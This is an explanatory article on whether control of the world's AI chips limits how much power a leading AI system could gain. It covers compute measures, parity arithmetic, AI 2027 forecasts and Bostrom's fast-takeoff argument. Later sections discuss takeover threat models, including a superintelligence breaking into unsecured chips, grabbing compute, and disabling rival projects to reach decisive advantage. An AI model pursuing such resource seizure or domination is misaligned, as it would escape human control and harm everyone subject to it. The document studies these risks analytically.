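# Compute share and AGI dominance: how far control of the world's computing power limits what one AI system can do

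## What compute is and what a share of it means

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. The chips are expensive, and the world's finite stock of them is divided among many holders. People have long worried that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work, might go on to dominate everyone else. But an AI system can do only as much as its chips allow, so the share of the world's chips behind a leading system might limit its power over rivals.

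At the end of 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, put its share of the compute then operating at 10% to 15%. It is arguable whether OpenAI also had the best model at that date, but even if it did, others held the remaining seven-eighths and could run somewhat weaker models on it, rent it out, or refuse to. Whether the better model would still win depends partly on what the eighth is a share of and partly on what counts as winning.

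### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and nearly all the work of making or running one is multiplication and addition. AI chips do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Developers use the chips for training, research and inference, which make different demands on the hardware.

Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters against data. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interview with the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim. The processors have to keep exchanging results, so developers usually put them close together and connect them with very fast links. Newer methods reduce this communication and let distant sites train one model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*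 (2025) points out that low-communication training changes how a developer can use compute but does not imply that training needs less of it. According to the same paper, the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that own and rent out data centres on a very large scale, are likely to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt the new methods too.

Research compute goes to experiments, most of them much smaller than a full training run. It's easy to overlook because no product comes directly out of it, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

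Inference means running a finished model for its users. Each request is a fairly small job that can go to any data centre holding a copy of the model, and demand rises when people are awake. Heim calculates that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute.

Much of the same hardware can do all of this, and developers move it between uses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the filing for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's split in 2025 was closer to even. Two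 developers with the same total compute can therefore devote quite different amounts to research. For example, a developer that has an eighth of the world's chips and uses half of them to serve customers has a sixteenth of the world's chips left for building its next model.

### Units

The basic measure of a chip's speed is operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Because numbers this large are hard to grasp, analysts count in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100e, had a peak of roughly 3.4 × 10²¹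 operations per second.

These are theoretical peak speeds. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. "Compute" can also mean the total number of operations used in a training run, rather than a rate. For instance, 100,000 H100e working at 40% of peak for 90 days would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

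Companies seldom disclose chip counts, but they sometimes disclose electrical power in gigawatts, which converts only loosely to computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses about 945 H100e per megawatt for a recent mix of Nvidia chips but only about 754 for Amazon's Trainium2, on which Anthropic relies heavily. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 and estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4, or 74% as much. Epoch AI's central estimates, in H100e, put Anthropic at 68% of OpenAI. A gigawatt figure may also refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole building, cooling included, and the building can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the equipment.

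As chips improve, a company's share of the world's compute depends more on whether it is measured in watts or in operations. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, the industry analyst Dylan Patel says the newest chips give three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. A company that bought most of its chips this year therefore has a larger share of the world's compute measured in operations than in watts.

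Tokens per second measure output. A token is the chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. As a rule of thumb, each token requires about two operations for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an H100 at its theoretical peak could produce 10,000 tokens a second (in practice considerably fewer, mostly because of memory). With ten times as many parameters, the figure drops to 1,000. Better software can increase the number of tokens a fleet produces without changing its H100e count, and one token from a strong model may be as useful as many from a weak one. Chip counts leave out both effects, and much of the disagreement about compute share is about how large they are.

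### A share of what, and whose

A company's share of the world's compute depends on which chips count toward the total. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating if installation lags sales by three months, and 12 million if it lags by six. OpenAI's 1.7 million is about 9% of the total sold, and 11% or 14% of the total operating, depending on the lag.

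A stricter denominator would count only chips suited to frontier models, leaving out those that are old, have too little fast memory, or are scattered in small installations. Suitable chips are harder to count, because suitability is a matter of degree and sometimes depends on the owner's choices. Meta uses many of its chips to pick posts and advertisements for its social networks, but it could turn at least some of them over to frontier models and has been shifting its priorities that way.

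A company's share of new chips can also differ from its share of existing chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's figures, but Dylan Patel says they are taking about 30% of what the industry adds in 2026. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate a company's share of all chips soon approaches its share of new ones. The end-2025 figures are therefore already old. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing by only 3x.

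The numerator is no firmer. A company can own chips, rent them, use them or control them, and each measure can give a different total. OpenAI owns very few of the chips it uses. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably gets less than half of that. Some models also run on another company's chips for that company's customers. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, on hardware that may amount to another quarter of OpenAI's fleet, and OpenAI cannot reassign that hardware to research. Dylan Patel counts Amazon's equivalent service for Claude as Anthropic's compute, since Anthropic books the revenue. Epoch AI includes such capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't. An analyst studying income might reasonably count it in both cases, but for questions of power it matters more who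 can redirect the chips.

A hypothetical company, Alder, shows how much the answers can differ. Alder owns 1 million H100e, rents 2 million more, and decides what all 3 million do. A cloud company runs Alder's models for its own customers on another 1 million. Chip makers have sold 20 million H100e worldwide, of which 15 million are operating, and 10 million of those suit frontier models. The 4 million H100e connected with Alder are all among those 10 million.

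| What counts as Alder's | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns: 1 million | Chips sold: 20 million | 5% |
| Chips it can direct: 3 million | Chips operating: 15 million | 20% |
| Chips running its models: 4 million | Chips suited to frontier models: 10 million | 40% |

Every row is correct, yet the last figure is eight times the first. "Compute share" without further qualification means the definition in the middle row, the fraction of the world's operational AI compute that a named holder can direct at a given time.

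The named holder of a share can be a country, a company or an AI model. Writing on export controls usually uses countries, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies together at just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. But a national figure combines competing firms, which the government may not be able to direct. A model is a less clear-cut holder than a company, because an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, could be running on a large part of the world's chips while its developer directs none of them.

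A single running copy of an AI system would use a tiny share of the world's compute. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host (no relation to his guest), guesses that a gigawatt might sustain about a million AI workers. That comes to a kilowatt each, or very roughly one H100e, which is one part in 16 million of the operating stock. An AGI's power looks negligible if AGI means one such copy, but formidable if it means all of them acting together. Holden Karnofsky used the second meaning in a 2022 blog post, quoted by a commenter on *Counting AGIs*, when he wrote that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Both numbers are rough guesses, and the copies' combined power also depends on whether they cooperate, which can't be determined by counting chips.

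A share is also different from an amount. If the world's stock of compute triples while a developer's own stock stays the same, the developer's share falls by two-thirds, but it can still do every training run it could do before. Whether it can build a given system depends on the amount it has, and its share matters when the outcome depends on what everyone else can do at the same time.

### What dominance would mean

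People use "dominance" for outcomes of very different sizes. The mildest is market leadership, which means having the most revenue, the most users or the best-regarded model. It doesn't require the most chips. A late-November scoreboard in Parekh's personal newsletter, *AI* (2026), listed annualised revenue of $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, although OpenAI had started the year with more compute. Market leadership can change hands within months, and it leaves rivals in business.

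A much stronger claim is that one developer's systems produce more than half of the world's useful AI output. This depends directly on compute share, because a developer with an eighth of the chips would need to get more than seven times as much useful work from each chip as everyone else gets on average.

Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The term concerns the power to coerce, which may not require doing most of the world's AI work and may not follow from it. A small fleet of AI systems might design one decisive weapon, while a developer with the majority of AI output would still face states with armies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to think such an advantage is less likely than advocates of an AGI race suppose. One is that a country about to fall behind may turn to sabotage or even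 missile strikes before the leader can use its lead. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously, but they list turning a lead in AI capability into one as a separate challenge from getting the lead.

### When compute is what binds

Calling compute "the limit" on any of these outcomes means that it is the binding constraint, so more compute would raise output but more of the other inputs would not. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week and enough researchers to design 300. Doubling the researchers leaves it at 100 experiments, while doubling the chips takes it to 200, so compute is the binding constraint. Once the laboratory has chips for 300 experiments, the researchers' ideas become the binding constraint and further chips sit idle. This holds only if neither input can substitute for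 the other. If the researchers can design experiments that need fewer chips, more of either input raises output, and the question becomes how much.

Companies' own statements show why the strict definition is worth keeping. OpenAI told investors in 2026 that "compute is now a product constraint", in a memo that Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes. OpenAI was justifying its heavy spending, so the line is partly a sales pitch. But Anthropic, the rival it was comparing itself with, also reports in its filing that customers want more than its compute can supply. That's decent evidence that more chips would have raised sales, but not that nothing else would have. Compute was scarce throughout the period between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold while its spending on compute rose 3.8-fold, according to figures from Tom's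 Hardware. Most of that difference presumably came from better models, fuller use of the chips and customers willing to pay more.

The same test applies to the developer with the best model and an eighth of the chips, with power over rivals replacing revenue. There are three main views on what limits this developer. The first is that compute share does, because chips are scarce and other people can withhold them. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares chips to oil, which others can also withhold. The second is that software does, so a system able to keep improving its own methods could get enough from a small share to overtake rivals with many times the hardware. The third is that lasting dominance depends on economic feedback, in which a lead earns money that buys more chips and more industry, and these widen the lead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*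 works through this process for whole countries, but acknowledges that its simplest version is unrealistic.

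## The case that compute share limits an AI system's power

Most people who argue that compute share is the limit were writing about US export controls on AI chips, so they usually compare countries, but the argument is much the same for a company or a single AI system. An AI system acts through running copies, and every copy needs chips. The world's stock of chips can't grow much within a few months. Rivals hold most of that stock and run models about as good as the leader's. The leader's share of the world's AI work is therefore about equal to its share of the compute, so a system with an eighth of the chips faces seven times as much AI labour as its own.

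### Chips as workers

The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote colleagues. How many of these workers an economy can employ depends directly on its compute. If two countries have equally good models and one has ten times the compute, it can employ ten times as many. IAPS likewise thinks that compute may become directly convertible into many kinds of cognitive labour as AI agents improve. Oil and steel, which it compares with compute, only supplied machines that people had to operate.

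This part of the argument is hard to dispute, because every copy of an AI system needs some chips to run, even if better software can reduce the number.

The world's stock of computing power is roughly fixed only over short periods. CEPA's *Compute AI bubble or bottleneck* finds bottlenecks at every stage of supply, from chip factories, packaging and fast memory to power generation and grid connections. Even so, the stock tripled in 2025, growing by about 10% a month. At that rate, it would change little during a contest that lasted a few weeks but would grow substantially over two years.

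Whether rivals run comparable models depends on the state of the market, which can change. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. It put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group judged that the real lead among the top American companies was zero to two months. The group's *Why America Wins* attributes such small gaps to methods leaking between companies, which hire each other's researchers, read each other's published papers, and learn a good deal just from using a competing model.

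Companies that own chips but have no leading model can run an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's index, the most capable open-weight model in May 2026 was Kimi K2.6, which scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the previous August. This nine-month lag matters for some kinds of work but hardly at all for others.

### Whether scarcity makes up for itself

IAPS compares compute with oil because compute is useful, scarce, concentrated in a few hands and possible to control. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, and IAPS argues that the production of advanced chips is more concentrated than oil production. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. But export controls can be evaded. According to RAND, TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei through an intermediary,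 in breach of the export rules. Together, these dies had roughly the computing power of a million H100 chips.

IAPS's evidence that compute is useful is mostly about how much compute a developer has, not its share of the world's total. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and models trained with more compute have scored better on tests of reasoning and mathematics. This is good evidence that a developer gains from having more chips, but a rival's chips hurt that developer only where the two compete for the same customers, a military lead or the next batch of chips.

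The best-known objection came after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that rivalled American ones and cost far less to train. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, John Villasenor concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation". He argued that the controls were pushing Chinese companies towards efficient methods, and that China would have both those methods and advanced chips once it could make its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a similar view, and credits DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the best chips.

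IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on imported chips, companies would sell their chips, and universities, which have little compute, would produce a growing share of new algorithms. The opposite is happening. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks having less compute is better overall, but Villasenor doesn't quite claim that. Scarcity could produce efficient methods even if every Chinese company would gladly take more chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) answers his point more directly by arguing that American companies with plenty of chips also work constantly on efficiency, and that scarcity limits the experiments that lead to efficient methods.

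IAPS also argues, more convincingly, that developers respond to an efficiency gain by training larger models and serving more users, rather than just training the same model on half the chips, so they still want all the compute they can get. Once a method has spread, everyone with compute gets the same benefit from it, and their relative positions depend on compute again. A developer that kept the method to itself would keep the advantage, so this argument holds only as long as methods spread.

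RAND's comparison with factories explains why DeepSeek's success doesn't refute the argument. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't build many of them. Similarly, a country with little compute can concentrate enough of it to train a competitive model but may then be unable to run that model on a large scale. DeepSeek was also less short of chips than people first thought. AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's success partly to a large purchase just before the controls took effect. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, though sceptical, grants that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered, but says that China is pursuing a different approach.

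### The arithmetic of a share

A simple formula gives an idea of how much better a leader's system would have to be to make up for a small share. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured everything that goes into it. Let s be the leader's compute share and a its productivity advantage, meaning how much more useful work it gets from one unit of compute than its rivals do. If the world's compute is 1 and rivals get one unit of work from each unit of compute, the leader does s·a units of work and everybody else together does 1 − s. So:

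leader's part of AI work = s·a / (s·a + 1 − s)

If the leader holds a share s of the world's compute and gets a times as much work from each unit as everyone else does, it matches everyone else combined when s·a = 1 − s, or a = (1 − s)/s. With equal productivity, a is 1 and the leader's share of the work is s.

| Compute share | Part of AI work if a = 1 | If a = 2 | If a = 10 | If a = 100 | a needed for parity |
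|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 21% | 58% | 93% | 7.3 |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% | 999 |

The compute argument is much more convincing against a group with 0.1% of the world's computing power than against OpenAI, which had close to 12% at the end of 2025. The smaller group would need to get 999 times as much from each chip as its rivals do to match the combined output of the rest of the world. If it only had to outproduce one rival of equal size, any advantage per chip would be enough.

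The formula depends on two assumptions. One is that work scales linearly with compute, so a fleet four times as large does four times as much. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubts this, because he thinks returns to scale in AI are strong and small outfits will find it very hard to compete with giant data centres. Suppose the leader has 12% of the compute and 22 rivals have 4% each. If a fleet four times as large did eight times the work, the leader would do 19% of the total even without better software. If it did only twice the work, the leader would do 7%.

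Which of these is closer depends on the kind of work. Answering customers' questions adds up almost linearly, because each answer is a separate small job. Training favours concentration, since many small training runs don't combine into one large model. In research, scattered rivals waste effort by duplicating each other's work, so if 22 laboratories all find the same improvement, the world gains only one. Some tasks can't be done by a weaker model at all, however many copies of it are running. The leader's advantage on those tasks has no finite value, so the formula isn't useful for them.

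The other assumption is that rivals use their compute for work comparable to the leader's. If they use half of it for something else, the advantage the leader needs to match them also falls by half.

### How many copies

The formula uses only fractions, but the numbers of copies behind them are large. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates, using an inference model fitted to real test runs, that a large group of the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, so dividing by 35 gives about 14 million to 570 million simultaneous streams of text. A developer with 12% of that capacity could run about 1.7 million to 69 million streams, compared with about 30 million software engineers in the world.

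The range is wide mainly because long inputs take more computing power to process. The highest figure is for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and the lowest is for requests with 128,000. At 25,000, which is typical of AI agents that write code, the estimate is 6 billion tokens a second, and a 12% share gives about 21 million streams. An AGI working on long projects would need long inputs, so the lower part of the range is probably more realistic.

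The estimate covers only two kinds of Nvidia chip, the GB200 and GB300, which make up about 40% of the world's supply. If the other chips did equally well for their speed, these numbers would be 2.5 times as high. The estimate also covers only one open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Running a larger model or setting aside half the chips for research would reduce the number of copies. A stream is also not equivalent to a worker, since it can run day and night, but a hard problem might need many streams at once. Dwarkesh Patel's guess of a million AI workers per gigawatt would have given OpenAI about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, close to the bottom of the range.

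The rest of the world could run many more copies than the leader. But if the leader's two million capable copies worked together around the clock, they might still overwhelm a particular company, or a government that was slow to use its own share of compute.

### What AI 2027 projected

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projected that the world's stock of computing power would grow from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027, and that the leading company's share would rise from 5–10% to 15–20%. On the formula above, a leader with 20% would need a productivity advantage of only 4 to match everybody else combined.

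He also estimated how such a company would divide its compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean projects that even a company trying to automate all of its research would give its AI researchers only 6% of its compute. His table for the last quarter of 2027 has 600,000 copies running on that 6%, while his summary gives about a million, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The company could run many more, but the extra copies would take chips away from the experiments that all of them need to test their ideas. In this projection, compute limits research mainly by limiting experiments, which run short well before researchers do.

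Dean called his figures on the uses of compute a best guess rather than an informed forecast. His figures on the amount of compute have been fairly accurate so far. He projected a world stock of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million sold by then. When AI Futures Project checked its own predictions, it found compute growth mostly on pace, although overall progress on its measures was only about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Dean's forecast of how compute would be divided looks less accurate. He expected customers to take 30% in 2025, but inference took about half at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, leaving less for research than he had assumed.

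The forecast belongs to a scenario in which a company with less than a fifth of the world's compute builds a superintelligence, so it isn't evidence that a small share keeps a leader safely contained. The AI Futures Project nevertheless holds that "it all comes down to compute", and supports this with a model of AI multiplying research talent. In that model, a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, make progress only 25 times as fast, because they have to wait for compute. The AI Futures Project uses this to argue that China's larger pool of talent can't make up for having fewer chips. But a company whose research ran 25 times as fast as its rivals' would make about two years of ordinary progress in a month, and its rivals' models would soon stop being comparable. The figure of 25 comes from a model and hasn't been observed, but if it is roughly right, compute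 can be the bottleneck in research without keeping the leader's share of the work small.

### Which chips count against the leader

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that all compute outside the leader's control limits the leader's power. Much of that compute isn't used to compete with anyone's AGI. According to Epoch AI, the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other chips were used to select posts and advertisements, generate images, run models for biology and robotics, or serve cloud customers.

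If r is the share of the world's compute that rivals use for comparable work, parity requires an advantage of r/s instead of (1 − s)/s. On Epoch AI's central estimates, the other four of those five developers together had about 2.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. If they were its only rivals, OpenAI would have needed to be about 2.5 times as productive to match them, rather than 7.3 times. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because this leaves out Chinese developers and everybody who runs open-weight models.

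Owners could redirect the remaining chips to AI. Dean estimated that Google and Meta each used about 30% of their compute for AGI development at the end of 2024, and he expected this to rise to 90% for Google and 80% for Meta by 2027. In an emergency, a company could presumably stop ranking advertisements and run the best model it could get, though it would lose a good deal of revenue and would first have to notice the emergency and agree that it was one. A leader that could win within days would mostly face the compute that rivals were already using for frontier models, while one that needed a year would face much more of their other compute.

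Owners can also rent their chips to the leader. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100e and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A deal like this moves compute from the leader's rivals to the leader. Suppose a leader has 12% of the world's compute and its active rivals have 30%, so it needs an advantage of 2.5. If it rents 4% from them, it has 16% against their 26% and needs an advantage of only about 1.6. Scarcity gives rivals a reason to keep their chips, but it also raises the rent they can charge.

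Rivals may instead join forces as the stakes rise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game in which players act as governments and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. The players tried to accumulate compute and researchers, and several teams often reached the goal at the same time. They usually formed national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. These results are the recollections of three facilitators, and the rules of the game may have encouraged some of them, so they are weak evidence of how likely any of this is. They do cast doubt on whether a leading American company should count other American companies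 as rivals in a crisis. By the figures IAPS uses, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so an American bloc could do most of the world's AI work without better software than anyone else.

AI Futures Project thinks the compute that a single project can bring together matters more than national totals. It expected China to put 10% of the world's compute into one national project, and the leading American company to have 15% to 20%. The American company would then have more compute than the Chinese project and could win even with slightly worse software. Its small share of the world total would limit it only if the owners of the remaining 70% or more used their compute against it.

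## The case that a small share can be enough

In most of the comparisons so far, a better system is equivalent to some number of copies of a weaker one, so rivals can catch up by running more copies. People who think a small share can be enough doubt that extra copies always help. A hundred beginners who vote on every move will still lose at chess to a grandmaster, because none of them sees the moves that matter. If a contest between AI systems depends on something only the leader's system can find, such as a way into a rival's computers, the leader could win with 1% of the world's chips.

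Humans are the usual example of what a better mind can do. In *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on how a new kind of AI might suddenly overtake everything else, Steven Byrnes (2025) points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people have invented farming, computers and rockets, all with the same brain design. But this took billions of these better minds and thousands of years of passing on what earlier people had learned. A lone person without that inheritance wouldn't have got far.

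### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument that a single project could end up in control of the world. It begins with the speed at which an AI improves:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Neither has a unit, so the formula can't predict a date, but it does show how progress might speed up. Once an AI can do most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to optimisation power. Unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly, the AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a short time, which Bostrom calls a fast takeoff.

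A fast takeoff can turn a short lead in time into a huge lead in ability. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If going from human level to superintelligence takes three weeks, the leader finishes before the rival starts, but if it takes three years, the two go through it almost together. When the AI Futures Project last checked, the lead among American companies was no more than two months, so the argument applies to them only if takeoff lasts weeks, or at most a few months. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this family of views the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. One of its advocates, Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

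The leader also has to keep its advance from rivals and then use it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), reviews Bostrom's reasons for thinking it could. The parts of an AI system could all share one goal, unlike employees, who leak secrets and pursue their own interests. A rival that discovers the leader's method still needs time to switch to it, and the leader can disable competing projects in the meantime. The leader may also have fewer of the doubts and internal disagreements that have held back powerful human organisations.

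Wu accepts much of this but doubts that it leads to domination. A superintelligence doesn't automatically have a decisive advantage, because a rival only slightly less intelligent may be able to resist it. The leader also may not know about every rival project, and it can't disable the ones it hasn't found.

### Hardware overhang

A fast takeoff could happen without waiting months or years for new hardware if there is a hardware overhang. In an overhang, the chips needed for a much more powerful AI are already installed, and only the software to use them well is missing. If a new method did the same work with a hundredth of the computing power, a developer with 16,000 H100e, or 0.1% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, could do what had previously taken 1.6 million H100e, which is nearly the size of OpenAI's whole fleet at that date.

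In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, participants asked why such an overhang would still exist when someone built a human-level AI. If more hardware were cheap and helpful, developers would already have used it to make up for poor software. Similarly, Bostrom imagines a human-level AI learning very fast by reading the internet, but it would probably have read most of the internet on the way to human level. Later developments support this objection, since developers now train on enormous amounts of text and say they are short of chips. One participant suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike current methods that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, but admitted that the sudden jump would then need an explanation.

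An overhang, like any gain in efficiency, favours a small developer only until its rivals have the method too, unless the developer uses that time to get hold of other people's chips. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence would do this. It could break into unsecured chips or rent chips before the price rises, and the extra chips would make it better at getting more.

### What the brain suggests

The human brain is the main reason to think that chips could do far more than they do now. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusts most estimates how many operations it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.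 Another starts with the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain that computers can already roughly match, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. He also used the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate an upper limit.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He considered estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second but does fewer in practice, so one H100 roughly corresponds to one brain. The table shows how many such minds could run on two shares of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, assuming roughly one H100e per mind.

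| Operations a second per mind | H100e per mind | Minds on 0.1% of world compute | Minds on 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 1.6 million | 190 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 16,000 | 1.9 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 160 | 19,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 0 | 1 |

On the middle estimate, a group with one-thousandth of the world's compute could run 16,000 minds as capable as people. That would be a remarkable research staff, but many companies employ more people than that, and none dominates the world. All the world's AI chips together could run only 16 million such minds, compared with 8 billion people. For a small share to be enough, the minds would have to be much better or faster than human ones. The brain shows that human-level minds need not take much arithmetic, but it doesn't show that much better or faster ones are possible.

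AIs with human abilities may still need a lot of memory. Carlsmith assumes that memory and the connections between chips are good enough to keep the processors busy, and warns that they often aren't. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing that much would take 125,000 of them. An AI with human abilities could presumably manage with far less than a simulation does, but nobody knows how much less.

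### Why today's models are different

Today's language models don't need more arithmetic than a brain to run. A model using 100 billion parameters to write 35 tokens a second needs about 7 × 10¹² operations a second, less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The extra computation that models need is mostly for training. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* puts the computation a person does in a lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much, and GPT-4 still couldn't do many things that an ordinary adult can.

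Byrnes blames this on imitation. Language models get most of their ability from predicting text that people wrote, which produces useful skills quickly but, he thinks, makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. Children can go further than their examples. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created a new one, whereas a model trained without any grammatical text wouldn't start producing grammar. Others in the discussion think he underrates what models learn from imitation, since training on code also makes them better at quite different tasks.

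Whoever is right about imitation, frontier developers build their models in broadly similar ways, so none of them gets a thousand times as much from a chip as its competitors do.

### A different kind of AI

Byrnes expects somebody to replace language models with an AI that learns the way the brain does. He attributes most of human intelligence to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units that all learn in much the same way. The human genome is small, so the instructions for building a brain can't be very long. He infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, and calls it the "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

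He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such an AI to human level from scratch, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. That is less than a millionth of the world's operating compute. Ten H100s running at full speed for two weeks would perform about 2.4 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-4's training took. Spread over 30 years of human life, that comes to about 2.5 × 10¹³ operations a second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. If he is right, either the brain does fairly little computation or the new AI would have to learn more efficiently than people do.

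Byrnes also expects very little warning. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks it will take at most about 30 person-years of research, and no more than two years, to reach superintelligence. The AI 2027 scenario assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes compares his AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. He says AlphaZero was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but needed very little extra work to go far beyond it. Unlike Bostrom's argument, his doesn't depend on the AI improving itself, because he expects the discovery alone to produce most of the progress.

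The most detailed reply beneath the essay argues that people would build worse versions of this AI first. An early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts. That would be 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 50,000 H100e running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. Only a large company or a government could afford it. Companies with huge data centres would therefore be using the new AI for research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

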